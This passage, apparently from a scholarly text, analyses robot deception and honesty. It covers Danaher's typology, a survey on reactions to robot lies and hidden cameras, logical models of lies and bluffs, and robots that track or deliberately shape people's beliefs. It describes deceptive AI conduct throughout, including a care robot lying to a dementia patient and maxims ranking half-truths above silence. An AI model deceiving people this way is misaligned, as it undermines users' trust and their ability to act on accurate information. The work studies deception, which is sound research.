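- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot does have. For example, a robot may turn its eyes away from you while it films you with a concealed camera.

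Danaher thinks that superficial state deception is usually not deception. He argues that we should judge a robot's feelings by its behaviour, as we do other people's, and that we are entitled to treat its affection as genuine if its affectionate behaviour is consistent and rich enough. A pair of painted eyes is not enough to show that a robot can see. The psychologist Sherry Turkle takes the opposite view, that "simulated feeling is never feeling".

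Danaher's argument is stronger for people than for robots. Hana's friends can judge one another only by their behaviour, but the robot's engineers can check what makes it sigh. If a timer makes it sigh every forty minutes, its behaviour is no longer the best evidence about its feelings, even if that behaviour is the only evidence Hana has.

Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious of the three types and calls it a form of betrayal. People relax when a robot looks away because they would if a person did. He recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, since the robot may be acting for someone out of sight.

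### Which deceptions people mind

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Andres Rosero and colleagues tested reactions to Danaher's three kinds of deception. Each of their 498 participants read one of three stories.

In the first case, a care robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, and the robot knows that reminding her may be painful. It tells her he will be home soon. In the second, Alex rents a holiday house with a robot housekeeper that seems able only to clean. Alex does not know that it records video as it works. In the third, a robot without feelings is helping Anita, a shop worker, carry a couch. It says it will be sore tomorrow, and she asks another colleague to take its place.

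Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said whether its behaviour was deceptive.

| Story | Kind of deception | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's husband | External state | 23 | 62 | 55% |
| The housekeeper's camera | Hidden state | −75 | 78 | 73% |
| The sore robot | Superficial state | −39 | 60 | 55% |

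The robot that told Maria a plain lie was the only one whose behaviour people approved of on average. They disapproved most of the housekeeper robot, which stated nothing. A ban on lying would therefore rule out the behaviour participants liked best without preventing the one they liked least.

When asked how they would justify what the robot did, 58 per cent of those who read about Maria gave one of the common reasons, that the lie prevented harm or spared her feelings. Only 24 per cent of those who read about the camera gave a common reason, such as that it was there to deter burglars, and 36 per cent said the filming could not be justified. Of the 161 people who read the camera story, 111 said that the owner or manager of the house had been deceptive too. In each of the other stories, at least three quarters of readers thought that only the robot had deceived anyone.

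Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so the survey can't show that the kind of deception caused these differences. The lie to Maria was kind, while the camera invaded a guest's privacy. People might have been more forgiving of a robot that concealed a sensor for detecting falls. The couch story also doesn't settle the dispute between Danaher and Turkle, because readers were told that the robot had no feelings, and Danaher's argument is about cases where people can judge only by the robot's behaviour.

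### Four rules, from weak to strong

Engineers who wanted to protect Hana from false beliefs could choose among four increasingly demanding rules:

1. Tell no lies.
2. Don't try to give anyone a false belief.
3. Don't knowingly give anyone a false belief, even as a side effect.
4. Correct the false beliefs you notice.

To avoid lying, the robot needs only its own beliefs and a filter that blocks statements it believes are false. If it is also to joke and tell stories, it needs a record of what it wants Hana to believe. By following the rule against lying, the robot gives up little in conversation except white lies. But the rule still allows it to mislead Hana by saying "I put it in the drawer this morning", by glancing at the drawer, or with the hidden camera.

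A robot that must not try to give anyone a false belief has to check its aims as well as its sentences. Whenever its plan includes making Hana believe something, by whatever means, it must consider whether it believes that thing itself. If it has no opinion, it should drop the aim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael knows nothing about a bridge's condition but convinces Gertrude that it is safe. The bridge is dangerous, and on some definitions he has deceived her.

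This check catches the misleading truth, the double bluff and the glance. The robot can apply it even if it predicts Hana's reactions badly, because it can recognise what it is trying to do even if the attempt would fail. The robot could no longer invent a cover story for her surprise party, and it couldn't bluff at cards unless the engineers made an exception for games. It could still keep quiet or refuse to answer. But if bald-faced lies are lies, engineers would also need to keep the ban on lying, because bald-faced liars aren't trying to make anyone believe them.

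Forbidding the robot to cause false beliefs knowingly is much harder, because it must then predict the side effects of everything it says and does. This rule would cover the robot that played yesterday's sentence to stop the alarm. The robot must also consider everyone listening. If it says "It's in the usual place" to Hana and her nurse, the nurse may think of the cabinet upstairs while Hana thinks of the drawer.

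To avoid such misunderstandings, the robot would have to add many qualifications. Sometimes it could not tell the plain truth. If the robot expects that Hana, who distrusts it, will go to the drawer when told "It is upstairs", the rule forbids the sentence, and the robot has to show her the medicine instead. The engineers would also have to decide how sure the robot must be before it counts as knowing that a remark will mislead. If each of ten remarks has an independent 10 per cent chance of misleading her, the robot doesn't know that any particular one will, but there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one does.

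Even this rule misses a common case. Suppose the robot told Hana at breakfast that her medicine was in the drawer, then moved it an hour later. Her belief is now false, although nothing the robot said was false or misleading at the time. Only a rule about correcting false beliefs requires the robot to tell her. To follow that rule, the robot would need to keep track of what Hana believes, including what she has heard from visitors and the television.

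A robot that corrected every false belief it noticed would be unbearable, because it would interrupt constantly, tell visiting children the truth about Santa Claus and give away other people's secrets. In Maria's home, it would have to tell her that her husband was dead every time she forgot. Grice noted that saying too much can also mislead, because listeners may look for a point in the extra information. *The morality of deception* argues that misleading someone differs greatly, and in principle, from merely not revealing what one knows. It also finds no good argument that lying is worse, other things being equal, than deceiving by implicature. If both claims are right, engineers have little reason to ban only lies, and good reason to limit the robot's duty to correct false beliefs. The robot could correct only the beliefs it helped to cause and those that Hana is about to act on in a way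 that would harm her. Her belief about the medicine meets both conditions.

### Honesty as cooperation

*Truthful AI* equates honesty with sincerity. By that standard, the robot is being honest when it says "I put it in the drawer this morning", and so is Mary when she talks about Valentino's illness.

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, reject this view. They argue that an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in what they are doing together. This applies to keeping a promise or playing a game fairly as well as to speaking. A good reason must be one that a well-informed friend would point to. Hana may trust the robot more after its misleading answer, but a friend who knew about the cabinet upstairs would advise her to trust it less.

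On one account, being honest in speech means following Grice's Cooperative Principle. Obeying the maxim of Quality, by saying only what one believes and has evidence for, isn't enough. For example, Saint Athanasius was rowing along a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away", he replied, and rowed past them. He believed what he said, but he told them less than they needed to know. On this account honesty comes in degrees, so he was less dishonest than an outright liar would have been.

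Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add a fifth maxim, Consideration. Under this maxim, a speaker shouldn't assert something if she has reason to think that the listener, judging it by her evidence, would have too much at stake to rely on it. In their example, Norma has read the weather report and reasonably believes that it won't rain, but she knows that she is sometimes wrong. Bob is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, so she shouldn't simply tell him that it won't rain. She could if he only wanted to know whether to take an umbrella on a short walk.

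Suppose the robot is 97 per cent sure that Hana's medicine is upstairs, but a visitor has been in the room since it last looked. If Hana is just curious, "It is upstairs" is enough. If a paramedic is waiting for the medicine, she would want to know about the visitor. The plain answer is sincere in both cases, and only the maxim of Consideration tells the robot to mention the visitor. To follow that maxim, the robot must represent what Hana will use the answer for and how she would judge its evidence. It must also account for its own habits. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe Suze, who sincerely praises a friend's music but knows that a wish to please sometimes clouds her judgment, and that she often can't tell when it does. Her plain praise isn't fully honest, because the friend is deciding whether to show the music to a producer.

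The maxim doesn't guarantee that what the listener comes to believe is true. For example, a general called Orelia tells her king that they will win a battle, because her oracle said so. If she believes that the king trusts oracles as much as she does, she has spoken honestly, however unreliable the oracle is.

The two views agree about most of the replies to Hana. On both views, "It is in the drawer" is dishonest if the robot believes otherwise, while "It is upstairs, let me fetch it" is honest and also keeps her off the stairs. The views disagree about "I put it in the drawer this morning", which is sincere but uncooperative, and about silence, which is not insincere but does not give Hana the information she asked for. The cooperative view fits the example better, since Hana asked in order to find her medicine, and neither the misleading answer nor silence helps her do that.

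The double bluff is a harder test, because "It is upstairs" is true, relevant and as informative as Hana could want. To call it dishonest, we have to look at the plan behind it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues do this with Melanie, who is helpful and cooperative only to gain a man's trust and steal his money. Each of her acts gives him reason to trust her when considered alone, but reason to distrust her when considered as part of her plan. The same is true of the robot's sentence, so a robot could not ensure that it is honest by checking each sentence against a list of maxims.

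A robot that follows a rule of cooperation must volunteer the information Hana's question calls for, as well as avoid causing false beliefs on purpose. It doesn't have to correct every mistake she makes, since most of them have nothing to do with the conversation. It may also tell her the truth when she is likely to disbelieve it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues say that someone who tells a carefully checked truth has been honest even if the listener takes it for a lie.

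They also answer *Truthful AI*'s objection that a merely sincere system could state careless falsehoods or adopt convenient beliefs. They argue that careless falsehoods break the maxims of Quality and Consideration, and that adopting a belief in order to deceive people is part of a dishonest plan. This answers the objection to honesty as an ideal, but regulators would find cooperation even harder to check than sincerity, because it also depends on the listener's needs and the purpose of the conversation.

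Nejati-Mehr and colleagues limit their account. They think we can trust only something we can properly treat as a person, whereas we merely rely on something like an alarm clock. If the care robot is just a tool, it is neither honest nor dishonest. Engineers could still use the maxims as a design standard for it, since Hana needs a useful answer whether or not the robot is a person.

The norms of honesty also depend on the speaker's role. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that would hurt her client is not being dishonest, though a friend who did the same might be. Nobody has settled whether a care robot speaks as a nurse, a friend or an employee of the family that pays for it. Grice's principle refers to the purpose that the participants accept, and Hana asked her question because she wants to find her medicine. A care company therefore could not make "It is in the drawer" cooperative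 just by deciding that the purpose of its robots' conversations is to keep people calm.

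## Logical models of what a statement does to a listener's beliefs

To avoid giving a listener false beliefs, a robot has to work out what the listener will believe after it speaks. Dynamic epistemic logic offers a way to calculate this by representing people's beliefs as a model of possible situations and a statement as an operation that changes the model.

### Two places for the medicine

Suppose the robot has moved Hana's medicine to the cabinet upstairs. Hana doesn't know whether it is there or in the kitchen drawer, but she trusts the robot to know. An epistemic model of this case consists of a set of possible situations, the situations each agent has not ruled out, and the basic claims that are true in each situation. Here there are two situations and one basic claim, p, which stands for "the medicine is in the drawer".

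| Situation | Is p true? | Not ruled out by the robot | Not ruled out by Hana, before the robot speaks | Not ruled out by Hana, after "It is in the drawer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet (the actual one) | No | Cabinet | Cabinet, drawer | Drawer |
| Drawer | Yes | Drawer | Cabinet, drawer | Drawer |

The model must include the drawer row even though the medicine is upstairs. Hana thinks the medicine may be in the drawer, so her beliefs about the robot depend on what the robot would believe if it were.

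Logicians write Bₕp for "Hana believes that p" and Bᵣ¬p for "the robot believes that p is false". *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2013) defines an agent as believing a claim if it is true in every situation the agent has not ruled out. In the cabinet situation, p is false and the robot has ruled out every other situation, so Bᵣ¬p is true. Hana has ruled out neither place, so she believes neither p nor ¬p.

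Applying the definition twice gives nested beliefs, such as Bₕ(Bᵣp ∨ Bᵣ¬p), where ∨ means "or". The robot believes p in the drawer situation and ¬p in the cabinet situation, so the claim in brackets is true in both. Hana therefore believes that the robot has an opinion about where the medicine is, although she doesn't know what that opinion is. The robot correctly believes that she has no opinion.

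### A lie, step by step

In the best-known logic of announcements, every announcement is true, and listeners delete all the situations in which it is false. This can't work for lies, because if Hana's medicine is upstairs and the robot says it is in the drawer, the actual situation would be deleted. Van Ditmarsch therefore keeps every situation and changes only which ones the listener considers possible, a method that goes back to work by Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld in 1997.

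An announcement that p can be of three kinds, depending on what the speaker believes beforehand:

- It is truthful if Bᵣp, so "truthful" here means sincere.
- It is a lie if Bᵣ¬p.
- It is a bluff if ¬(Bᵣp ∨ Bᵣ¬p), which means that the robot believes neither.

Now the robot tells Hana, "It is in the drawer." The calculation has four steps:

1. Check what the robot believes in the actual situation. It believes ¬p, so the announcement is a lie.
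2. Find every situation in which the robot believes p. The drawer situation is the only one.
3. Strike every other situation from Hana's record. This removes the cabinet from both rows of the table.
4. Leave the robot's record as it was.

The last column of the table shows the result. In the actual situation, Hana considers only the drawer situation possible, so she believes p. The robot believes p in the drawer situation, so she also believes that the robot believes p (BₕBᵣp). She believes that the two of them now share this belief, that each knows the other shares it, and so on without end. But the robot still believes the medicine is upstairs, and it believes that Hana has been deceived.

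The fourth step prevents the robot from updating on its own lie. If we treated the lie as an outsider's false announcement that the robot believes p, everyone would update on it, including the robot, which had already ruled out the drawer and would now rule out the cabinet too. Van Ditmarsch points out that such a speaker would believe its own lie and end up with contradictory beliefs.

Only the first step distinguishes a lie from a sincere statement. If the medicine had been in the drawer, the same words would have changed Hana's record in the same way. We could allow for bluffs by adding situations in which the robot has lost track of the medicine. Hana would strike those out too, because she assumes the robot believes what it says.

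The calculation itself gives the listener only a belief about what the robot believes. She forms a belief about the medicine because she trusts the robot's information. Suppose she also thinks that a visitor may have moved the medicine upstairs without the robot noticing. If that had happened, the robot would still sincerely say "It is in the drawer", so its statement doesn't rule out this possibility for her. She then believes that the robot believes the medicine is in the drawer, without believing it herself.

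### When the listener knows better

If Hana watched the robot carry the medicine upstairs, she has already ruled out the drawer. The lie then rules out the cabinet too, leaving no situation she considers possible. In this model, she believes whatever is true in every situation she has not ruled out, so with none left, she believes everything, including that the medicine is in the drawer and that it isn't. The logic remains consistent, but it is a poor model of how anyone reacts to an obvious lie.

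A liar cannot always foresee this problem. Van Ditmarsch uses an old riddle in which Anne and Bill each hear a whole number, 0 or higher, and both know that their numbers are one apart. Anne hears 2 and Bill hears 3. Anne says, "I know your number", which is a lie, because for all she knows Bill could have 1 or 3. Bill knows that she has 2 or 4 and could not know his number in either case, so he doesn't believe her. But Anne had some reason to try, because if Bill had heard 1, he would have believed her and wrongly concluded that she had 0.

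One remedy is to make listeners sceptical, so that they ignore any statement they already believe is false. Hana then goes on believing that the medicine is upstairs, and she concludes that the robot is lying if she believes it knows where the medicine is, or mistaken if she believes it has the wrong information. A sceptical Bill can also get a hint from Anne's lie. If she had 4, she would have known that he couldn't believe her, so her attempt suggests that she has 2.

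Sceptical listeners are hard to help, though. If Hana were one and wrongly believed that the medicine was in the drawer, an honest robot could never correct her by telling her where it really was.

Another remedy is to rank situations by plausibility. An agent then believes what is true in the most plausible situations it has not ruled out, and knows what is true in every situation it has not ruled out. Hana might find it more plausible that the medicine is in the cabinet without ruling out the drawer. She also ranks explanations of what the robot says. Van Ditmarsch suggests a charitable order, in which a sincere statement is most plausible, then a bluff, then a lie. When the robot says "It is in the drawer", her ranking of explanations takes priority over her ranking of locations. She now finds it most plausible that the robot is sincere and the medicine is in the drawer, so she changes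 her mind without contradicting herself.

She also considers the less plausible combination possible. If she opens the drawer and finds it empty, she concludes that the medicine is upstairs and the robot lied. If she had considered it possible that the robot was misinformed, she would charitably conclude that instead.

This remedy makes Hana too easy to persuade. In the film *The Invention of Lying*, which van Ditmarsch discusses, the hero tells people one thing, then the opposite, then the first thing again, and they believe him every time. Hana would believe him every time too, because her ranking of explanations never changes. Van Ditmarsch leaves it to later work to model listeners who remember past lies and adjust.

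Another remedy, used by Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026) in *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, is a logic in which a claim can be true, false, or both, and a contradiction does not imply everything else. They apply it to lies, mistakes and recovery from them, and regard most contradictions as provisional, like temporary conflicts between database entries. In such a logic, Hana could hold both "in the drawer" and "upstairs" as an unresolved conflict until she looked, while still disbelieving that the moon is made of cheese. That seems closer to what a sensible person does with conflicting reports than believing everything or automatically taking one side.

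### Statements that change their own truth

Statements about Hana's beliefs are harder to handle because hearing one can change whether it is true. Suppose the robot says, "The medicine is upstairs, and you don't believe it is." This is true when the robot says it. If Hana accepts it, she comes to believe the medicine is upstairs, which makes the statement false, though she has learned that it was true when the robot said it. Such sentences are named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who discussed similar ones in the 1940s.

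The robot could also use this form to lie, by saying, "It is in the drawer, and you don't believe it is." For van Ditmarsch, the lie succeeds if Hana comes to believe that the medicine is in the drawer. She can't consistently believe the whole sentence, because she would have to believe that the medicine is there while believing that she does not believe it. A robot that checked for lies by asking whether it wants Hana to believe the whole sentence could miss this one, so it should ask about each part.

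People are often forgiving about false statements of this kind. Van Ditmarsch imagines two colleagues who both know that a third is getting divorced but have never discussed it. One tactfully begins, "You may not know that she is getting divorced." He believes this is false, but his colleague is unlikely to call him a liar.

A lie can also become true because someone tells it. In *True Lies*, Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018) simplify by leaving out the speaker and counting any false announcement as a lie. They sort announcements by whether they are true before and after people hear them. The table gives an example of each type, in which the medicine is upstairs and Hana is unsure where it is.

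| Before | After | Name | What the robot might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Successful | "It is upstairs." |
| True | False | Self-refuting | "It is upstairs, and you don't believe it is." |
| False | True | True lie | "It is in the drawer, or you believe it is." |
| False | False | Impossible lie | "It is in the drawer." |

The true lie depends on the two situations in the model. In the cabinet situation, the medicine is not in the drawer and Hana does not believe it is, so both halves of the sentence are false. In the drawer situation, the first half is true. Hana therefore rules out the cabinet and comes to believe that the medicine is in the drawer. Her belief makes the second half true, and therefore the whole sentence, even though the medicine is still upstairs.

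"You believe it is in the drawer" is a less interesting example. Hana knows what she believes, so if she is unsure where it is, she can't believe the sentence. In the logic without sceptical listeners, hearing it makes her believe everything, including that it is in the drawer, so the sentence becomes trivially true.

In a different version of the riddle, Bill's lie also becomes true. Anne first says that she doesn't know his number, and Bill lies that he knows hers. Anne, who has 2, concludes that Bill has 1, since only then could he know her number. She says that she now knows his number, which is an honest mistake. Bill can tell that she would not have believed him if she had 4, so he now knows that she has 2.

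Other lies come true because of what people do. In an example from Ågotnes and colleagues, two friends are hesitating about going to a party. Someone tells each of them that the other is going, so they both go. Modelling this requires an operation that changes the facts as well as one that changes beliefs. The legend of the ancient Chinese general Pang Juan is a different case because, as Ågotnes and colleagues observe, he would have died whatever the message was. An enemy carved "Pang Juan dies under this tree" on a tree. When Pang Juan lit a torch to read it, the light gave away his position, and he died there in an ambush.

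To decide whether a sentence is a lie, a robot must compare the sentence with the beliefs it holds before speaking. If it used its prediction of what will be true afterwards, it would approve the true lie about the drawer and block a sincere statement about Hana's ignorance.

### Adding intention

Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves out intention, and Ågotnes and colleagues note that logics with only belief operators do not model it. In these logics, a statement is a lie if the speaker believes it is false, which is the same condition a sincerity filter checks. The servant Igor's polite "Madam is not at home" and the wolf in Hana's story would therefore both count as lies.

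*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) adds operators for intention and communication to the belief operator B used above. Iᵣp means that the robot intends p, and Cᵣₕp means that the robot communicates p to Hana. The table gives some of the paper's definitions, in which ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "brings it about that".

| Act | Definition | What the robot is doing |
|---|---|---|
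| Lie | Cᵣₕp ∧ Bᵣ¬p ∧ IᵣBₕp | It believes the medicine is upstairs, says it is in the drawer, and wants Hana to believe that. |
| Lie about truthfulness | Cᵣₕp ∧ Bᵣ¬p ∧ IᵣBₕBᵣp | It says the same, but wants Hana to believe that it believes what it says. |
| Bullshit | Cᵣₕp ∧ ¬Bᵣp ∧ ¬Bᵣ¬p | It has no idea where the medicine is, but says it is in the drawer. |
| Intentional bullshit | Bullshit ∧ IᵣBₕp | It has no idea, but wants Hana to believe its answer. |
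| Deception by lying | Lie ⇒ Bₕp | Its lie causes Hana to believe that the medicine is in the drawer. |

The definition of a lie that Sakama and colleagues published in 2010 closely matches the traditional one. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, compared formal definitions with the philosophical conditions for lying. A good definition should include the four traditional conditions but should not require the lie to succeed. Among the definitions in the review, the 2010 definition was the first to meet this standard. A definition that Caminada proposed in 2009 had left out the listener.

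Heidenreich also faults a 2003 definition by Barry O'Neill because it required only an intention that the hearer believe the speaker to be sincere. But some lies do seem to work that way. Sakama and colleagues borrow an example in which a crime boss knows that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and the agent doesn't suspect that he knows. The boss tells the agent that there are no informants in the organisation. He can't expect the agent to believe this, but he wants the agent to think that the boss believes it. Similarly, if Hana had found the medicine upstairs, the robot might say "It is in the drawer" to hide that it had moved the medicine. The definition of a lie about truthfulness covers both cases.

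Neither definition covers the cheating student who says "I did not cheat" when the dean knows that he did, since he isn't trying to change the dean's beliefs about the cheating or about his own sincerity. Philosophers who count this as a lie would need a definition closer to Caminada's, which requires only that the speaker state something he disbelieves, and they would also need some way to exclude jokes.

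Bullshit, a term that Sakama and colleagues take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, has the same belief condition as van Ditmarsch's bluff. Their example is a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends shares without knowing whether they are any good. He doesn't care whether his client believes the advice, as long as he sounds like an expert. Bullshit is intentional when the speaker wants to be believed, as when a salesman on commission praises a product he knows nothing about.

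Deception differs from the other acts because it has to succeed. Its definition is too broad because it does not require p to be false. It would count Pablo Ibbieta's lie to his guards as deception, although Gris really was in the cemetery. Adding ¬p would exclude such cases.

Sakama and colleagues also define a "lie with an objective", in which the speaker says something he disbelieves to make the hearer believe something else. For example, a woman tells a telephone salesman that she has something on the stove so that he will think she can't talk. This definition drops the requirement that the speaker intend the hearer to believe the statement itself, so it also covers Igor, who wants and expects his visitor to infer from "Madam is not at home" that the visit is inconvenient. A robot using this definition would wrongly classify the polite formula as a lie.

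The definition of a half-truth is longer than that of a lie because it depends on how the hearer reasons. Let q stand for "I put it in the drawer this morning". The robot tells a half-truth if it sincerely says q and wants Hana to believe both q and p, while believing that p is false and not telling her so. It must also believe that she does not yet believe p, and that she accepts that if q is true, p is true.

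Sakama and colleagues nevertheless recommend half-truths over the other forms of dishonesty. Under their maxims, an agent should not lie if bullshit would achieve its aim, should not do either if withholding information would, and should not do any of these if a half-truth would. A robot that followed this advice would tell Hana "I put it in the drawer this morning" rather than keep quiet. The ranking makes some sense as a measure of how far each statement departs from the speaker's beliefs. But it doesn't account for what Hana ends up believing, and the half-truth may leave her worse off than silence would.

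### What the logic proves, and for whom

The logic used by Sakama and colleagues is sound and complete, which means that the claims provable in it are exactly those true in all its models. Some of its theorems would be useful to an engineer. One is that whenever a speaker says something and wants the hearer to believe it, the statement is sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit. Another is that a lie joined to a sincere statement is still a lie, so a robot that says "It is in the drawer, and it is ten o'clock" is lying if it believes the first half is false, even if it believes the second.

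Two statements that are each bullshit can also be a lie when combined. Suppose the robot believes that the nurse rang only once, on either Monday or Tuesday, but doesn't know which. To reassure Hana, it tells her that the nurse rang on Monday and on Tuesday. It has no belief about whether either claim is true by itself, but it believes that they are not both true. If it wants Hana to believe both, it is lying about the pair. A filter that checked each claim separately and blocked only those the robot disbelieved would miss this lie.

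The theorem most relevant to whether a robot can knowingly avoid lying is that a liar always believes it is lying. Under the axioms, a robot that communicates, believes or intends something also believes that it does. So if it meets all three parts of the definition of lying, it believes that it does, and therefore believes that it is lying. Similar axioms cover what it does not communicate, believe or intend, so a robot that isn't lying also believes that it isn't. Both results depend on the axioms' assumption of perfect self-knowledge, which an engineer can't give a robot by proving the theorem.

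The logic also assumes that agents believe every logical consequence of what they believe, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Suppose the robot has recorded that the nurse takes the medicine upstairs every Tuesday and that today is Tuesday, but has not concluded that the medicine is upstairs. It tells Hana that the medicine is in the drawer and wants her to believe it. Most people would call this a careless mistake. In the logic, however, the robot already believes that the medicine is upstairs, so it is lying. Van Ditmarsch sets aside such mistakes because his agents are fully rational. The same assumption applies to the listener, so a robot that relied on it would expect Hana to see at once everything that follows from its words.

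Intentions similarly extend to their logical consequences. If the robot intends Hana to believe that the medicine is in the drawer, it must also intend her to believe that it is in the drawer or on the moon. Van Ditmarsch's logic assumes that listeners hear every statement instantly and perfectly, and believe a lie either completely or not at all. It cannot represent Hana mishearing the robot or becoming only 60 per cent sure.

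Even with perfect reasoners, an engineer would need to combine the two approaches. Van Ditmarsch's logic models what Hana will believe after a statement, but not what the robot is trying to achieve. Sakama and colleagues represent the robot's aim but not how Hana's beliefs change, and they say a temporal or dynamic logic would suit that better. They also treat intention as a basic operator, so the engineer can't use their logic to work out what a robot intends. The engineer would have to read that from the robot's plans, or infer it by testing whether the robot would still say "It is in the drawer" if Hana were certain to believe it anyway.

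## How robots estimate what a person believes

A robot can calculate how a statement will change Hana's beliefs only if it knows what she already believes. The logical models start with those beliefs specified, but a robot in a house has to estimate them from what it sees her do.

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others. They often test it in children with the false-belief task, which dates from 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally believes the marble is. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the marble.

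Like Sally, Hana will have a false belief about where her medicine is if she was in bed when the robot carried it upstairs. A robot that keeps only one record of where things are can't represent her belief separately from its own. It can still avoid saying what it believes is false, but it can't foresee that a true statement like "I put it in the drawer this morning" will mislead her, or notice that she is already wrong.

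In a harder version, Sally secretly watches through a window as Anne moves the marble. Sally knows where it is, but Anne wrongly believes Sally still thinks it is in the basket. This is a second-order task because it requires judging what one person believes about another's belief. To predict whether Hana will trust it, a care robot needs the same ability. If she thinks the robot failed to notice a visitor moving her medicine, she will discount its answer, however well informed it is.

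A program could pass the basic test with a one-line rule that names the place where the object was when the person left. Passing therefore means more if the program also handles cases its makers didn't prepare it for.

### Keeping track of who saw what

Dissing and Bolander, in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, describe a robot that can. They used Pepper, a humanoid robot, and two depth cameras on tripods. People stood behind a table and moved three coloured cubes in and out of three numbered boxes. The system works in four steps:

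1. Software finds faces, bodies and the printed markers on the cubes and boxes, and calculates where each one is.
2. Simple rules turn movements into events. If a hand comes close enough to a cube, the person has picked it up. If the cube then disappears into the opening of a box, she has put it there.
3. The robot assumes that everyone in the room saw the event and that everyone outside missed it.
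4. It updates an epistemic model. The people who were present now consider only the new location possible, while those who were absent go on considering only the old one possible.

Suppose Ann puts the red cube in box 1 and leaves, and Ben then moves it to box 2. The model now contains two situations. In the actual one, the cube is in box 2, and Ben considers only this situation possible. Ann considers only the other one possible, in which the cube is in box 1 and Ben believes it is there. So the model also shows that Ann is wrong about Ben's belief. When asked where Ann believes the cube is, the robot looks up the answer in the model and says box 1.

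Fifty people who had never interacted with the robot played the roles of Sally and Anne in 25 runs, and the robot identified the false belief every time. But in most runs, someone had to repeat an action the robot had missed, usually because a fast-moving cube appeared blurred in the camera images. The perfect score is therefore good evidence for the robot's reasoning but not for its perception. If the robot misses a visitor moving Hana's medicine, the visitor won't repeat the action more slowly so that the robot can detect it.

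Dissing and Bolander also devised a new second-order task on paper and then acted it out. Ann leaves while the cube is in box 1. Ben moves it to box 2 and leaves, and Cas moves it back. Ann returns, moves it to box 2 herself and leaves again. Ann and Ben are now both right about the cube, but each thinks the other believes it is in box 1. The robot answered correctly, although nobody had programmed it for this task. The earlier systems that Dissing and Bolander surveyed kept a separate store of beliefs for each person and handled only first-order beliefs. The logic in Pepper doesn't limit how deeply beliefs can be nested, though the reported tests covered nothing beyond second-order beliefs.

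The robot can use what it knows about people's beliefs to decide when to speak. If someone says she has come for a cube, it tells her where the cube is only if she doesn't already know. If she reaches for a box that she wrongly thinks contains a cube, it tells her where the cube has gone.

The system has some limits that matter for honesty. It assumes the robot is never wrong about where things are, and its logic can't model announcements or people recovering from false beliefs. The robot could tell Hana that her medicine is upstairs, but couldn't then represent that she had changed her mind. Dissing and Bolander suggest fixing this by ranking situations by plausibility. They also leave intentions for later work, so their robot can represent what Hana believes but not what it is trying to make her believe.

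*Manipulating Mental States Through Physical Action* (Gray and Breazeal, 2014) describes a robot that could aim to give a person a particular belief. The robot ran a copy of its own software for each person nearby and fed the copy only what that person could see. These copies could contain further copies, down to two levels. Before moving, the robot simulated its possible actions at high speed and looked for a sequence that would produce the chosen belief.

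They demonstrated this with a game in which the robot secretly plays either a football or a cylinder, and its opponent wins by playing the same object. The robot's goal was for its opponent to see the football but not the cylinder, so it carried the football in plain view and hid the cylinder behind its back. Of 41 people who watched a video of this from the opponent's side, 31 chose the football and would have lost. After a second video revealed the trick, the number who wanted the robot on their team in future games rose from 10 to 26.

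The robot didn't lie, since it stated nothing. But its plan included a belief that it was trying to produce in someone else, and a robot would need that kind of entry to recognise its own lies. Gray and Breazeal point out that a robot could use the same method to inform people.

### Credences about credences

In Pepper's model, Hana either saw an event or missed it, but in practice the robot will often be unsure which. Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, sets out a framework in which each agent assigns probabilities to facts about the world and about the other agent, including the other agent's own probabilities and aims.

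Suppose the robot carried the medicine upstairs while Hana was dozing. It thinks there is a 0.7 probability that she missed the move, in which case her credence that the medicine is in the drawer is 0.9. If she saw the move, her credence is 0.05. Hana then gets up and walks to the kitchen. The robot thinks she would do this with probability 0.8 if she had missed the move and 0.2 if she had seen it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she missed the move rises to (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 0.90.

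The robot should keep the two possibilities separate. Before she got up, its average estimate of her credence was about 0.65, which suggests that she was undecided, but she was either fairly sure that the medicine was in the drawer or nearly sure that it wasn't.

Hana's belief after the robot speaks depends on what she thinks of the robot. In Gmytrasiewicz's example, you expect it to be about 60 degrees Fahrenheit outside, and your friend Joe tells you it is 45. Whether you should believe him depends on what you thought before, how well informed he is (his weather app may be set to the wrong city) and how sincere he is (he may be a prankster). Hana can reason about the robot in the same way. The table shows what happens if her credence that the medicine is upstairs is 0.1 and the robot tells her, "It is upstairs."

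| Hana's view of the robot | Chance it would say this if the medicine were upstairs | Chance it would say this if the medicine were in the drawer | Her credence in "upstairs" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is usually right and sincere. | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Its answers are random. | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| It usually tries to trick her. | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.03 |

If Hana suspects a trick, the true answer makes her more confident that the medicine is in the drawer, as in a double bluff. Even if she trusts the robot, she is still far from certain, so showing her the medicine might work better.

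In this framework, Hana would judge whether the robot is sincere by considering what it stands to gain from each possible message. That depends on how it expects her to react, which depends on what it thinks she believes about it, and so on. An agent that followed this chain forever would never reach a prediction, so Gmytrasiewicz cuts the chain off at a finite depth. Agents at the bottom level have no model of anyone else and take messages literally.

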